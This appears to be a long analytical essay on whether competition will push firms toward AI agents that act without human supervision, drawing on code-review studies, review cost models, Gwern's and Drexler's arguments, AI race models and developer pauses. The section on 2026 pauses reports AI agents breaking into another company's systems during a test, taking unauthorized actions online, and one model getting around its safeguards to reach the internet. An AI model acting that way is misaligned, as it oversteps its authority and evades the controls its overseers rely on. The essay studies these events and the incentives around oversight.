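A software company's attempt to double its output illustrates Amdahl's law. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer proposes adding to a product, and a colleague normally reviews it before it is added.

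In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Total volume had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. Human reviews also became more superficial. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without one stayed at about half.

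The company didn't visibly suffer after it stopped reviewing every change. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, though this measure misses unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The researchers take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also chose an unusually favorable case, a firm that was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending for it. They document a manager's target and a shortage of reviewers, but it remains unknown whether a rival would have overtaken the company if it had kept reviewing everything.

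*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, where volunteers often do the reviewing, most pull requests that people had written with AI closed without any explicit review. When people do review such code, it may take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The paper found no extra rounds at its authors' company, but AI-written changes there took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

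Individual users relax their supervision as they gain experience, but they don't stop watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had moved from approving actions in advance to intervening when something went wrong.

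The same analysis covers agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. About 73 percent of these agents' actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. People had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 percent on complex ones such as writing a compiler. People seem to give up supervision partly because approving every step of a long task is tedious. If they did so only where mistakes are harmless, we might expect more involvement on complex tasks than on simple ones. These figures come from a single company, whose own model classified the actions.

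They are also getting old. Anthropic reports that since late 2025 the share of projects with coding-agent activity has more than doubled on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In August 2026, the company began replacing Claude Code's default approval requests with the automated check, which means many new users will never have approved each step.

People still intervene in many longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. We can't tell how many of these would have failed without it. Still, OpenAI's researchers have some of the best agents in the world and good reason to save time, and they find it worthwhile to keep steering. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to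 automate to take up more of the researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts.

Competition can explain the spread of AI agents only if firms that use them do better than firms that don't. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey. Among companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling up AI agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, while among smaller companies it stayed at 22 percent. But the share of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent.

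That figure shows that large firms are expanding their use of agents faster than they are finding profits to attribute to AI. It doesn't show that agents are unprofitable, because it covers every kind of AI and doesn't measure the size of the gains. The firms may be acting on expectations, or copying one another, as Alchian's firms did. Selection through profits is unlikely to have had much effect yet.

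About 6 percent of respondents attribute at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. Tinkoff and colleagues found that this group was more than three times as likely as the others to be scaling agents in most business functions, and also more likely to have worked out when a person needs to check the output. Either practice may be associated with the reported gains only because it tends to accompany the other, or good management may explain both practices and the gains.

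### When a check pays for itself

Suppose an AI makes a serious error in a fraction $p$ of its jobs, and a reviewer catches a fraction $d$ of these errors. Each error that gets through costs the firm $L$, and each review costs $c$, including any delay. The review is worth its cost if

$$p \times d \times L > c.$$

Take a single pull request. A reviewer who costs $100 an hour spends half an hour on it, so $c$ is $50. The AI makes a serious error in 2 percent of such jobs, and the reviewer catches half of them. The review then breaks even when an error costs

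$$L = \frac{50}{0.02 \times 0.5} = 5{,}000 \text{ dollars}.$$

Suppose a review costs $50 and has a 1% chance of preventing an error. If the worst outcome is a broken internal web page that costs $200 to fix, the review saves an average of $2 and the firm should skip it. If an error would corrupt the payroll and cost $100,000, the review saves an average of $1,000.

These numbers are invented, but $50 is a plausible price. The company that He and colleagues studied spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026. An active developer submitted about 44 pull requests that month, so the AI cost roughly $19 per pull request. A half-hour review at that price would cost more than twice as much as the AI that helped write the change.

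| Change to the example | Cost per error at which review breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | $5,000 |
| The AI makes a tenth as many errors | $50,000 |
| An automated check removes four errors in five first | $25,000 |
| The reviewer catches one error in ten instead of half | $25,000 |
| Each review also causes a delay that costs $450 | $50,000 |

Each of these changes becomes more likely as AI improves and reviewers get more to read, so firms will have reason to stop checking many things they check now. Reviewers also make mistakes. Where they do more damage than they prevent, as in the hotel-review experiment, letting them overrule the AI isn't justified, however serious an error would be.

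But the cost of an error can rise too. Firms give better agents more important work, and a thousand copies of one agent share its weaknesses, so a single flaw may cause a thousand failures at once. Gwern lists such correlated failures, regulation and the fear of rare disasters among the things that may "slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but says the pressure to adopt them will always exist. The inequality suggests that some work is an exception. If errors become ten times rarer and a hundred times more expensive, human review is worth ten times as much as before, and competition then works against a firm that drops it.

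A firm deciding whether to keep a human reviewer counts only the costs it bears itself. Suppose an error does $20,000 of damage, mostly to other people, and the firm has to pay only $4,000 of it. A $50 review that prevents an average of $200 of damage would then save the firm only $40, so the firm skips it. If the firm were liable for all the damage, it would keep the review. A law requiring a human signature would also keep the reviewer in place, but the reviewer could sign without reading.

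Competition can also lead firms to underestimate the risk of rare errors. If working without review carries a 1 percent chance of ruin each year, about 90 percent of the firms that try it will still be in business after ten years. They may have grown faster than their careful rivals because they saved the cost of review every year. The rivals will be tempted to copy them, since the survivors will seem to have judged the risk correctly even if they were only lucky.

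Unsupervised AI therefore fails the advantage condition where an error costs the firm much more than a check that would catch it. It meets the condition where errors cost much less than checking, as with code changes that a developer can undo in a minute, and in high-frequency trading, where waiting for a person would lose the whole profit.

Even if competition favors unsupervised AI, that alone is no reason to expect maximizers. A firm deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised wants the agent's errors to be rare and inexpensive. It cares how hard the agent pursues its objective only if that affects those errors or the value of the work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This habit could make an agent safer to leave unsupervised without making it a maximizer.

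## Whether acting makes an AI more capable than advising

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will be not only faster and more convenient than tools but also more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run will, on this argument, learn better than one that can't. Agents would then beat tools even at answering questions, so a buyer who wanted only good advice would still end up with an agent.

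### Choosing what to learn from

Most examples teach a learner very little. If a program that sorts photos is trained on 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat, it will learn to answer "dog" every time, and another dog photo won't help. A program that can select more cat photos to train on will improve faster.

To see how large the benefit can be, suppose a laboratory wants to know the temperature at which a glue fails. The answer lies somewhere in a range of 1,024 degrees, and the laboratory wants to find it to within one degree. Each test heats a sample to one temperature and shows whether the glue holds. If the staff must fix all the temperatures in advance, they need a test at every degree inside the range, which makes 1,023 tests. If they can choose each temperature after seeing the last result, they start in the middle, and every result rules out half of what remains. Ten tests are then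 enough. To locate the answer within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the range, the two methods need

$$n_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1, \qquad n_{\text{adaptive}} = \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

An answer a thousand times more precise requires about a million tests with the fixed plan and 20 with the adaptive plan. Gwern cites a survey of machine learning by Burr Settles that shows the same pattern for a simple classification problem.

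The adaptive plan can take longer because its tests must run one after another. If each test takes a day and the laboratory has enough ovens to run the fixed plan's tests all at once, the fixed plan finishes nine days earlier. Errors also do more damage to the adaptive plan. If one test in ten gives the wrong result, all ten halvings go the right way only 35 percent of the time. Running each test five times and taking the majority result raises that to about 92 percent but requires 50 tests.

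The laboratory can get this benefit while keeping control of its ovens. A program can suggest the next temperature and leave a technician to decide whether to run the test. The benefit comes from choosing data based on earlier results, which a tool can do as long as a person can keep up with its requests.

### From attention to self-play

Gwern finds the same advantage at several levels. Within a single computation, a translation program uses "attention" to give more weight to the words in the original sentence that matter most for the next word of the translation. In training, a program can select the examples it gets wrong and practice on those. In design, a search program can test neural networks with different numbers of layers and keep the one that performs best, instead of leaving the choice to an engineer.

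At the outermost level, a system acts on its environment. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, and in doing so reached positions that never came up in the human games.

Some skills are almost impossible to learn from a fixed collection of examples. Suppose a robot arm must make ten correct movements in a row to grip a cup, and a random movement is correct one time in ten. Only one random attempt in ten billion will succeed, so a collection of them will almost certainly contain no success to learn from. A robot that can repeat and vary its best attempt may learn to grip the cup if it gets some sign of progress along the way. Gwern concedes that without such a sign, an agent that explores at random might as well not be an agent.

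Human experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a program trained only on recordings of experts gets few examples of how to recover from such mistakes.

But "action" has a much wider meaning here than in the argument about customers. A translation program that chooses where to look is still a tool if it only hands its translation to a person. A search program may design a network that only answers questions. AlphaGo's practice games took place during development, and a program that learned Go by playing itself can suggest moves to a person without playing them. Most of Gwern's examples therefore show that acting helps while developers are building a system. The examples support using the finished system as an agent only where it must gather information as it works, such as by running code to test an answer, or must keep learning from its own actions after release.

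Gwern also acknowledges that systems with more choices are harder to build, can need much more computation to train and sometimes need more data. Gwern still predicts that they will perform better in the end, and that their advantage will probably grow as computers improve and tasks get harder.

### The superset proof

Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can turn itself into a tool by taking no action except communicating. Where other actions are useless, it can match the tool, and where they help, it can do better. In symbols, let $T$ be the set of ways a tool can behave, $A$ the larger set open to an agent, and $V(\pi)$ the value of behaving in way $\pi$. Since $A$ contains everything in $T$,

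$$\max_{\pi \in A} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in T} V(\pi).$$

The mathematics is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and neither is available. A real agent that can do everything a specialized tool does may still do the tool's job less well.

Gwern attaches two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where actions don't help, and it must look far enough ahead to benefit from its experiments. The first condition can be hard to meet. Suppose an office assistant handles 100 requests, and acting instead of just answering would save $50 on each of 10 of them. The assistant recognizes 8 of the 10 and saves $400. On the other 90, it should only answer. If an unwanted action costs $200, perhaps because the assistant deletes a file, two such mistakes cancel the gain. The assistant must therefore refrain from acting on 88 of those 90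 requests, nearly 98 percent, just to match a tool that never acts.

Computation used to train a system to act could have been used to train it to give better answers, so an agent should be compared with the better tool that the same amount of computation would have produced. The larger set $A$ also contains that tool's behavior, but the developer may not have enough computation to find it there.

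The proof also assumes that a given behavior has the same value whichever system produces it. This can be false if people trust one system more than another. A hospital might let a program read every patient's records if it can only display answers to a doctor, but refuse if it can also send e-mail. The program that can send e-mail then gives worse answers because it sees fewer records, even if it would never have sent a message.

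Finally, "never worse" allows a tie. Gwern admits that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent. A tie would give buyers no reason to prefer agents for their intelligence.

The essay *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a tool might advise. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the tool itself may be the most useful thing they have, so the best plan may be to turn it into an agent. This depends on which plans the tool considers. Google Maps only compares roads, so it will never propose driving the car itself. A planner that searches more widely might propose becoming an agent, but whether that plan is good depends on the same problems of error, training and trust.

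### Many bounded services

Drexler denies that advanced ability requires a unified agent. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, many systems each do a bounded job with limited time and resources, and one of those jobs is to develop new systems. His main example is translation. A superb translation system might need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but each job ends with the last sentence of the text. Improving the system's quality and efficiency concentrates its computing on translation and creates no pressure for it to plan for the future.

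Some of these services act. A fleet of self-driving cars, for example, may cover millions of miles a day, and the developer can pool the experience, train a better version and install it in every car, so no single car has to learn anything. This answers much of Gwern's learning argument, because the developer can use experience gained by acting to improve a tool as well as an agent.

Drexler then asks why anybody would build a single agent that keeps improving itself. He argues that AI can improve quickly without one, because developers can automate their research piece by piece with separate systems. Customers don't need one to get new services either, if developing a service is itself a service they can order. He concludes that military and economic competition give developers surprisingly little reason to build such an agent. He still thinks somebody probably will unless others prevent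 it, because so many people dream of building one.

Drexler also points out that a group of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent. One AI service can propose a design, another can criticize it, and a third can offer a rival design. The group might be able to do almost anything without acting like an optimizer, since no single objective explains what all its members do.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler over several months. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), he objects that many complex tasks don't divide into parts. For example, while writing his reply, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the reply. Developers could let the parts of a system learn their own division of labor, which Ngo expects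 to work much better than a division designed by people. But people might then not know what each part does, and Drexler's model requires every service to have a known task.

Ngo adds that services will need many of the same abilities, so it would be more efficient to build those abilities once, in a system that can learn new tasks quickly. The services also need an overseer to combine them, which for a large project would need broad knowledge of the world and have to plan over long periods. If the overseer were goal-directed, it could use all the other services to pursue its goal.

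He expects companies to remove people at this level too. A chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it is unnecessary, and the company might then give the combined system a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. In his report, Drexler responds to this kind of worry by separating tactics from strategy. The need for fast reactions can justify giving AI tactical control, but strategic decisions allow time for people to evaluate advice, and mistakes do more harm.

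Ngo accepts that AI services may replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before a single superhuman system exists. He predicts that unified agents will later overtake these services because their internal structure is more efficient. Whether he is right depends on how much ability is lost when the work is divided up, which could be very little in translation and a great deal in writing a philosophical essay.

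### Prediction as the main source of ability

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak observes that he is much weaker than a champion weightlifter, but that he and a forklift together are stronger than she is. The forklift adds strength without having any plans for it. In the same way, a language model that has learned to predict the next piece of text can add intelligence to a person who uses it or an agent built on top of it.

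Barak agrees that agents are useful and that people need not always stay in the loop. He disagrees with Gwern about where an agent's intelligence comes from. Developers can train a model on an enormous amount of existing text, but they can run far fewer training steps if the model has to act and wait for a reward each time. He estimated that prediction accounted for 99.9 percent of the computation behind GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and that a light "adapter" on top made it a chatbot.

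One reader replied that such a model is very easy to turn into an agent, and that competition pushes people to do so. Barak's account is compatible with this, but if rival agents all get most of their intelligence from the same kind of predictor, being an agent gives none of them a large lead in intelligence. Barak therefore thinks many competing agents are more likely than a single dominant one.

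However, a training stage's share of the computation is a poor measure of how much it adds to a model's ability. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had first trained on prediction and then by reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts and receives rewards for success. Prediction used nearly all the computation, as Barak's account implies. By DeepSeek's own figures, reinforcement learning took roughly 4 percent as much computing time, but it raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 16 to 71 percent.

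The proportions are also changing. xAI announced in July 2025 that it had trained its model Grok 4 by reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", so 99.9 percent is no longer a safe estimate for every leading model.

In Go, a program can learn everything it needs by acting. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned without any human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly and play millions of games against itself. Nobody can simulate a law firm that well, which is a good reason to start by training a legal assistant on existing text. And R1-Zero learned by trial and error to answer mathematical questions, so even this success for reinforcement learning could be sold as a tool.

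### One model in many roles

Drexler's report came out before large language models had shown how much one system could do. Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, says the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report had given him the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each job. Ngo was closer to right on this point, since developers did find it efficient to build the abilities that many tasks share only once.

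A reader of Barnett's post went further and saw a trend toward one huge system that acts as a unified entity. But copies of the same model can act as separate agents. A company can run thousands of copies at once, each with its own instructions and its own record of the job, and shut each one down when its job ends. Two copies can even have opposing tasks, as when one writes a program and the other looks for faults in it.

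Many current products combine a general model with other components, an arrangement known as a compound AI system. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler cites Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He sees such systems as a concrete form of the AI services he proposed. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, credits him with foreseeing that powerful AI would first arrive as a collection of services rather than an independent agent. But Biomni depends on a general model to coordinate these components, a role much like that of the overseer Ngo described.

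Drexler also makes an economic case for smaller models. The cost of training grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so the budget for one model with 500 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) would pay for

$$\left(\frac{500}{50}\right)^2 = 100$$

models with 50 billion each. Together they have ten times as many parameters. They can hold ten times as much knowledge only if they learn different things, however, and if each of them has to learn English and arithmetic first, much of the extra capacity goes to repetition. Drexler says that the expertise needed to build specialized models, and the difficulty of coordinating them, have limited the results so far. He expects AI to reduce both costs. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) also argue for specialization, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, and consider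 general intelligence a flawed concept for describing AI's future.

A comparison Anthropic published in June 2025 gives some support to both Drexler and Ngo. Anthropic's research system has a lead agent that divides a question among several temporary agents, which search at the same time and report back. On the company's own test, this system did 90 percent better than a single agent running the same model as the lead. But such systems typically process nearly four times as much text as a single agent, so the extra computation may explain much of the gain. Anthropic also found the arrangement poorly suited to work in which every agent needs the same background, including most programming. A large program, like Ngo's essay, is harder to divide than a broad search.

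### What unified agents would have to show

Customers can now buy both bounded services and agents that work on a long task from start to finish, so the variety condition is closer to holding than it was in 2019. But the two kinds of product overlap, because an agent that looks like a single system to its user may consist of fifty short calls to a model, each with a narrow assignment. Sales of such an agent are as much evidence for Drexler's design as for Gwern's.

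Showing that the advantage condition is met would require comparing two designs that use the same underlying model, have the same budget and do the same work. One would divide the work among bounded services, and the other would give a single agent a broad objective and let it run for weeks. The single agent would have to earn more after paying for its mistakes, and do so across enough of the market that the bounded services lost ground. Comparing an agent with a chatbot can't settle this, because bounded services can also run without a person approving each step. If the bounded services won, AI would still act with less supervision, but their success would give us no reason to expect one stable objective behind everything it did.

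## Competition among AI developers

A handful of companies decide how carefully to test AI systems and when to release them. Many people expect rivalry to make these companies careless. If the first team to build very powerful AI gains an enormous advantage, every team has a reason to skip precautions to finish sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents this argument as a small mathematical model that researchers still build on.

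### Trading safety for speed

In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. The other teams' precautions make no difference because those teams never finish their AIs.

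A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger $\mu$ is, the more the result depends on capability and the less a team can gain by taking risks.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and $e$ is 0.5. If the stronger team chose complete safety, the weaker one could win by setting its own safety just below 0.7. It would do so, because winning would be worth almost 0.7 to it and losing only 0.5. The stronger team therefore has to cut its safety, but it can stop at 0.6. The weaker team would then have to go below 0.3 to win, and losing is already worth 0.3 to it (a 0.6 chance of the rival's success, valued at 0.5). The stronger team wins, with a 40 percent chance of disaster.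 In general, a leader that is ahead by $\Delta$ chooses

$$s = \min\left(\frac{\Delta}{e},\, 1\right).$$

With the same lead but $e = 1$, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know less. Applying their formulas with $\mu = 1$, and averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have, gives these chances of disaster:

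| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, $e = 0.5$ | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, $e = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, $e = 1$ | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table. When everyone knows everything, the risk rises because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams on their own, so the leader has less room for precautions. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of five. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 5$, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five.

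The more surprising result is that development is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions. A team without this information has to choose one level of safety for every situation, including those in which it would have won anyway.

But the teams in this model can use information only for racing. Developers that want to slow down together also need information to check whether the others are slowing down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can choose to hold back, and hidden capabilities make that restraint harder to sustain. So I wouldn't conclude from the older result that AI companies should keep their progress secret.

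### What the race leaves out

In all three cases, the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had chosen complete safety. The race only makes the winner less careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff from the race. With two teams, $e = 1$, $\mu = 1$ and full information, that payoff is 1/6, compared with 1/2 if both teams could bind themselves to complete safety. A windfall clause is a promise to share any enormous profits, which gives a losing team less reason to take risks.

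The teams in the model cut their precautions because they foresee what their rivals will do. No team goes bankrupt for being careful, so this isn't selection in the economists' sense. The model also assumes that every team maximizes its expected utility, so it can't be evidence that competition produces maximizers.

The model applies equally whether the winner builds a tool or an agent. Its safety level could represent testing, protection against theft, or human approvals. The race would lead directly to AI that acts with less supervision only if a hurried team skipped the human approvals. A hurried team could just as well release a tool that gives bad medical advice. Predicting optimizer-like AI would require the further assumption that optimizers are quicker to build, which nobody in this literature has shown.

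The model also has a single finish line, whereas real developers release one product after another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyzes a race with many rounds. Two developers that are always safe earn an average of 59 points each. If one is always unsafe instead, it earns 121.6 points provided it avoids a disaster, and its safe rival earns only 5.4. If these are the only two policies available, both developers will be unsafe when the risk of disaster is below about 51 percent and safe when it is above 92 percent. In between, each does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so a believable promise might be enough to keep both safe.

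*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research raises the level of capability that is safe. Equally capable firms may both pause if they are only slightly above the safe level, but race if they are far above it, presumably because safety research would take too long to catch up. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favor slowing down. But under one simple assumption about how the danger grows, both firms may race at full speed even if safety research advances almost as fast as they do.

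AI developers can rush for reasons other than competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressure to race into impatience, the harm that a disaster does to others, and the contest for the prize. A company with no rivals could still be impatient and ignore harm to others. Showing that competition is responsible requires cases in which a developer would have been more careful if its rivals had been too.

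### A pledge that depended on rivals

Anthropic appears to be such a case. In 2023 it promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped this promise, citing a "collective action problem". According to the policy, if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

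Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is under control, but only while it believes it still has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safety measures are as good as theirs. The first promise closely resembles the leader's choice in the race model, since Anthropic will take as much care as its lead allows.

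The policy is good evidence that a developer feels the pressure, but not that careful developers lose. By its own account, the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement: its tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to implement the strictest security measures. A monopolist would have faced at least some of these problems. A company that relaxes its own rules also has an obvious interest in blaming its competitors.

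### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the following month that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

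Anthropic soon announced its own pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Its agents had also taken unauthorized actions on the internet during tests. For several weeks, the company stopped using its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks. According to Axios (2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*), it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new product features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work.

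On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. Within hours, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models because one of them had got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI described the pause as harmful to its competitive position.

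The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. An agent may exceed its authority because it pursues its task too hard or because it misunderstands its instructions. Either way, OpenAI didn't treat the behavior as something customers would pay for. But the company was under unusual scrutiny that month, and it had another flagship model to sell.

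The restraint continued after the summer's incidents. On November 30, Anthropic said that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Its CEO, Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to research how to make later models more capable. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards. According to Business Standard, OpenAI wanted them so that companies that take time to test their systems don't lose out to faster ones.

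These pauses are evidence against the simple prediction that no developer will slow down unless all of them do. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the developer gave up by pausing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company also kept releasing products during this time, including new models in September and November. The same article mentions a longer delay that probably set Anthropic back more. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If his estimate is right, that is a large sacrifice in this industry.

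Amodei (2026) believes that competition can also spread caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works better for a company in the lead, although being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He considers this a bad bargain because even Anthropic's standards seem to him far too low.

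### Losses that investors cover

Selection works through profits only if companies that earn more grow and companies that lose money shrink. In Alchian's account, loss-making firms disappear, while in Friedman's they survive only as long as outsiders support them. But OpenAI has expanded enormously while making losses, because investors expect it to be very profitable later. It reportedly forecast that it would burn through about $280 billion in cash by 2030.

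Outside funding on this scale can easily hide whether a practice helps or hurts a developer. Suppose a developer earns an extra $1 billion a year by letting its agents work without supervision, while investors put in $20 billion a year. A 5 percent drop in investment would cancel that gain. The developer's growth would then reflect investor sentiment more than the merits of unsupervised agents.

Investors select companies based on their expectations. They can see test scores, revenue and the number of users, but not which safety practices will have proved profitable by 2035. If they believe that agents are the future, they will give more money to companies that build agents, and agents will spread before anyone knows whether they are profitable. The growth condition then holds for whatever impresses investors, whether or not it earns a profit.

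Investors may also tolerate caution. Anthropic warned in its October prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Investors still bought the shares when trading began in November. The price rose about 7 percent on the morning the training delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a major index, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

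A developer can fail quickly if investors lose patience. It might run out of money in a bad year for the stock market, while a rival with the same practices survives because it raised money a few months earlier. Such failures would remove companies whether or not their practices were bad.

### Copying instead of bankruptcy

Large AI developers seldom disappear. A company that falls behind usually copies what worked elsewhere and releases another model. Anthropic introduced Claude Code, a programming agent, in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar agent in April, and Google did so in June. Within four months, three of the leading developers offered programming agents, and none of the three had gone out of business.

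A company that loses its independence may still pass on what it knows through employees who join another company. In 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a developer that had raised over a billion dollars the year before.

Copying can therefore partly replace elimination if selection acts on practices rather than companies, because a bad practice dies out when everyone abandons it, even if every company survives. This happens faster when results depend more on the practice and less on luck. Suppose 1 percent of a very large number of development teams use a better practice. Every quarter, each team compares its results with those of another team chosen at random, and if their practices differ, it adopts the practice of whichever did better. If the team with the better practice gets better results in 75 percent of comparisons between teams with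 different practices, half the teams will be using it after about 11 quarters. If luck matters so much that the figure is only 55 percent, this takes about 48 quarters, or 12 years.

The industry may not stay the same for 12 years. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of model capability. The lead on this index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. A company that takes six months to copy the leader will therefore usually see the lead change three or four times before it finishes. By then, it may be hard to tell which of the former leader's practices were worth copying.

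The stability condition could still hold despite this turnover. If all of those leaders sold agents, selling agents could have been an advantage throughout. But the turnover makes it unlikely that any single company's special methods stayed best long enough to take over the industry. It is also evidence against a race with one permanent winner. A developer that pauses for six weeks may lose the lead, but if the lead usually lasts only about seven weeks, it has a good chance of winning it back. Under the race model, the same figures are more worrying, because small gaps between rivals leave the leader little room for safety.

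AI developers can copy only what they can observe about a rival's product. They can see that Claude Code runs commands and that programmers like it, but neither they nor most users can see whether its model behaves as if it served one stable objective. A developer could train its own model on a successful model's outputs, which would transfer much of that model's behavior, including its tendency to stop and ask questions. Imitation is therefore well suited to spreading AI that acts with less supervision, but it would spread optimizer-like AI only if successful models already behaved that way.

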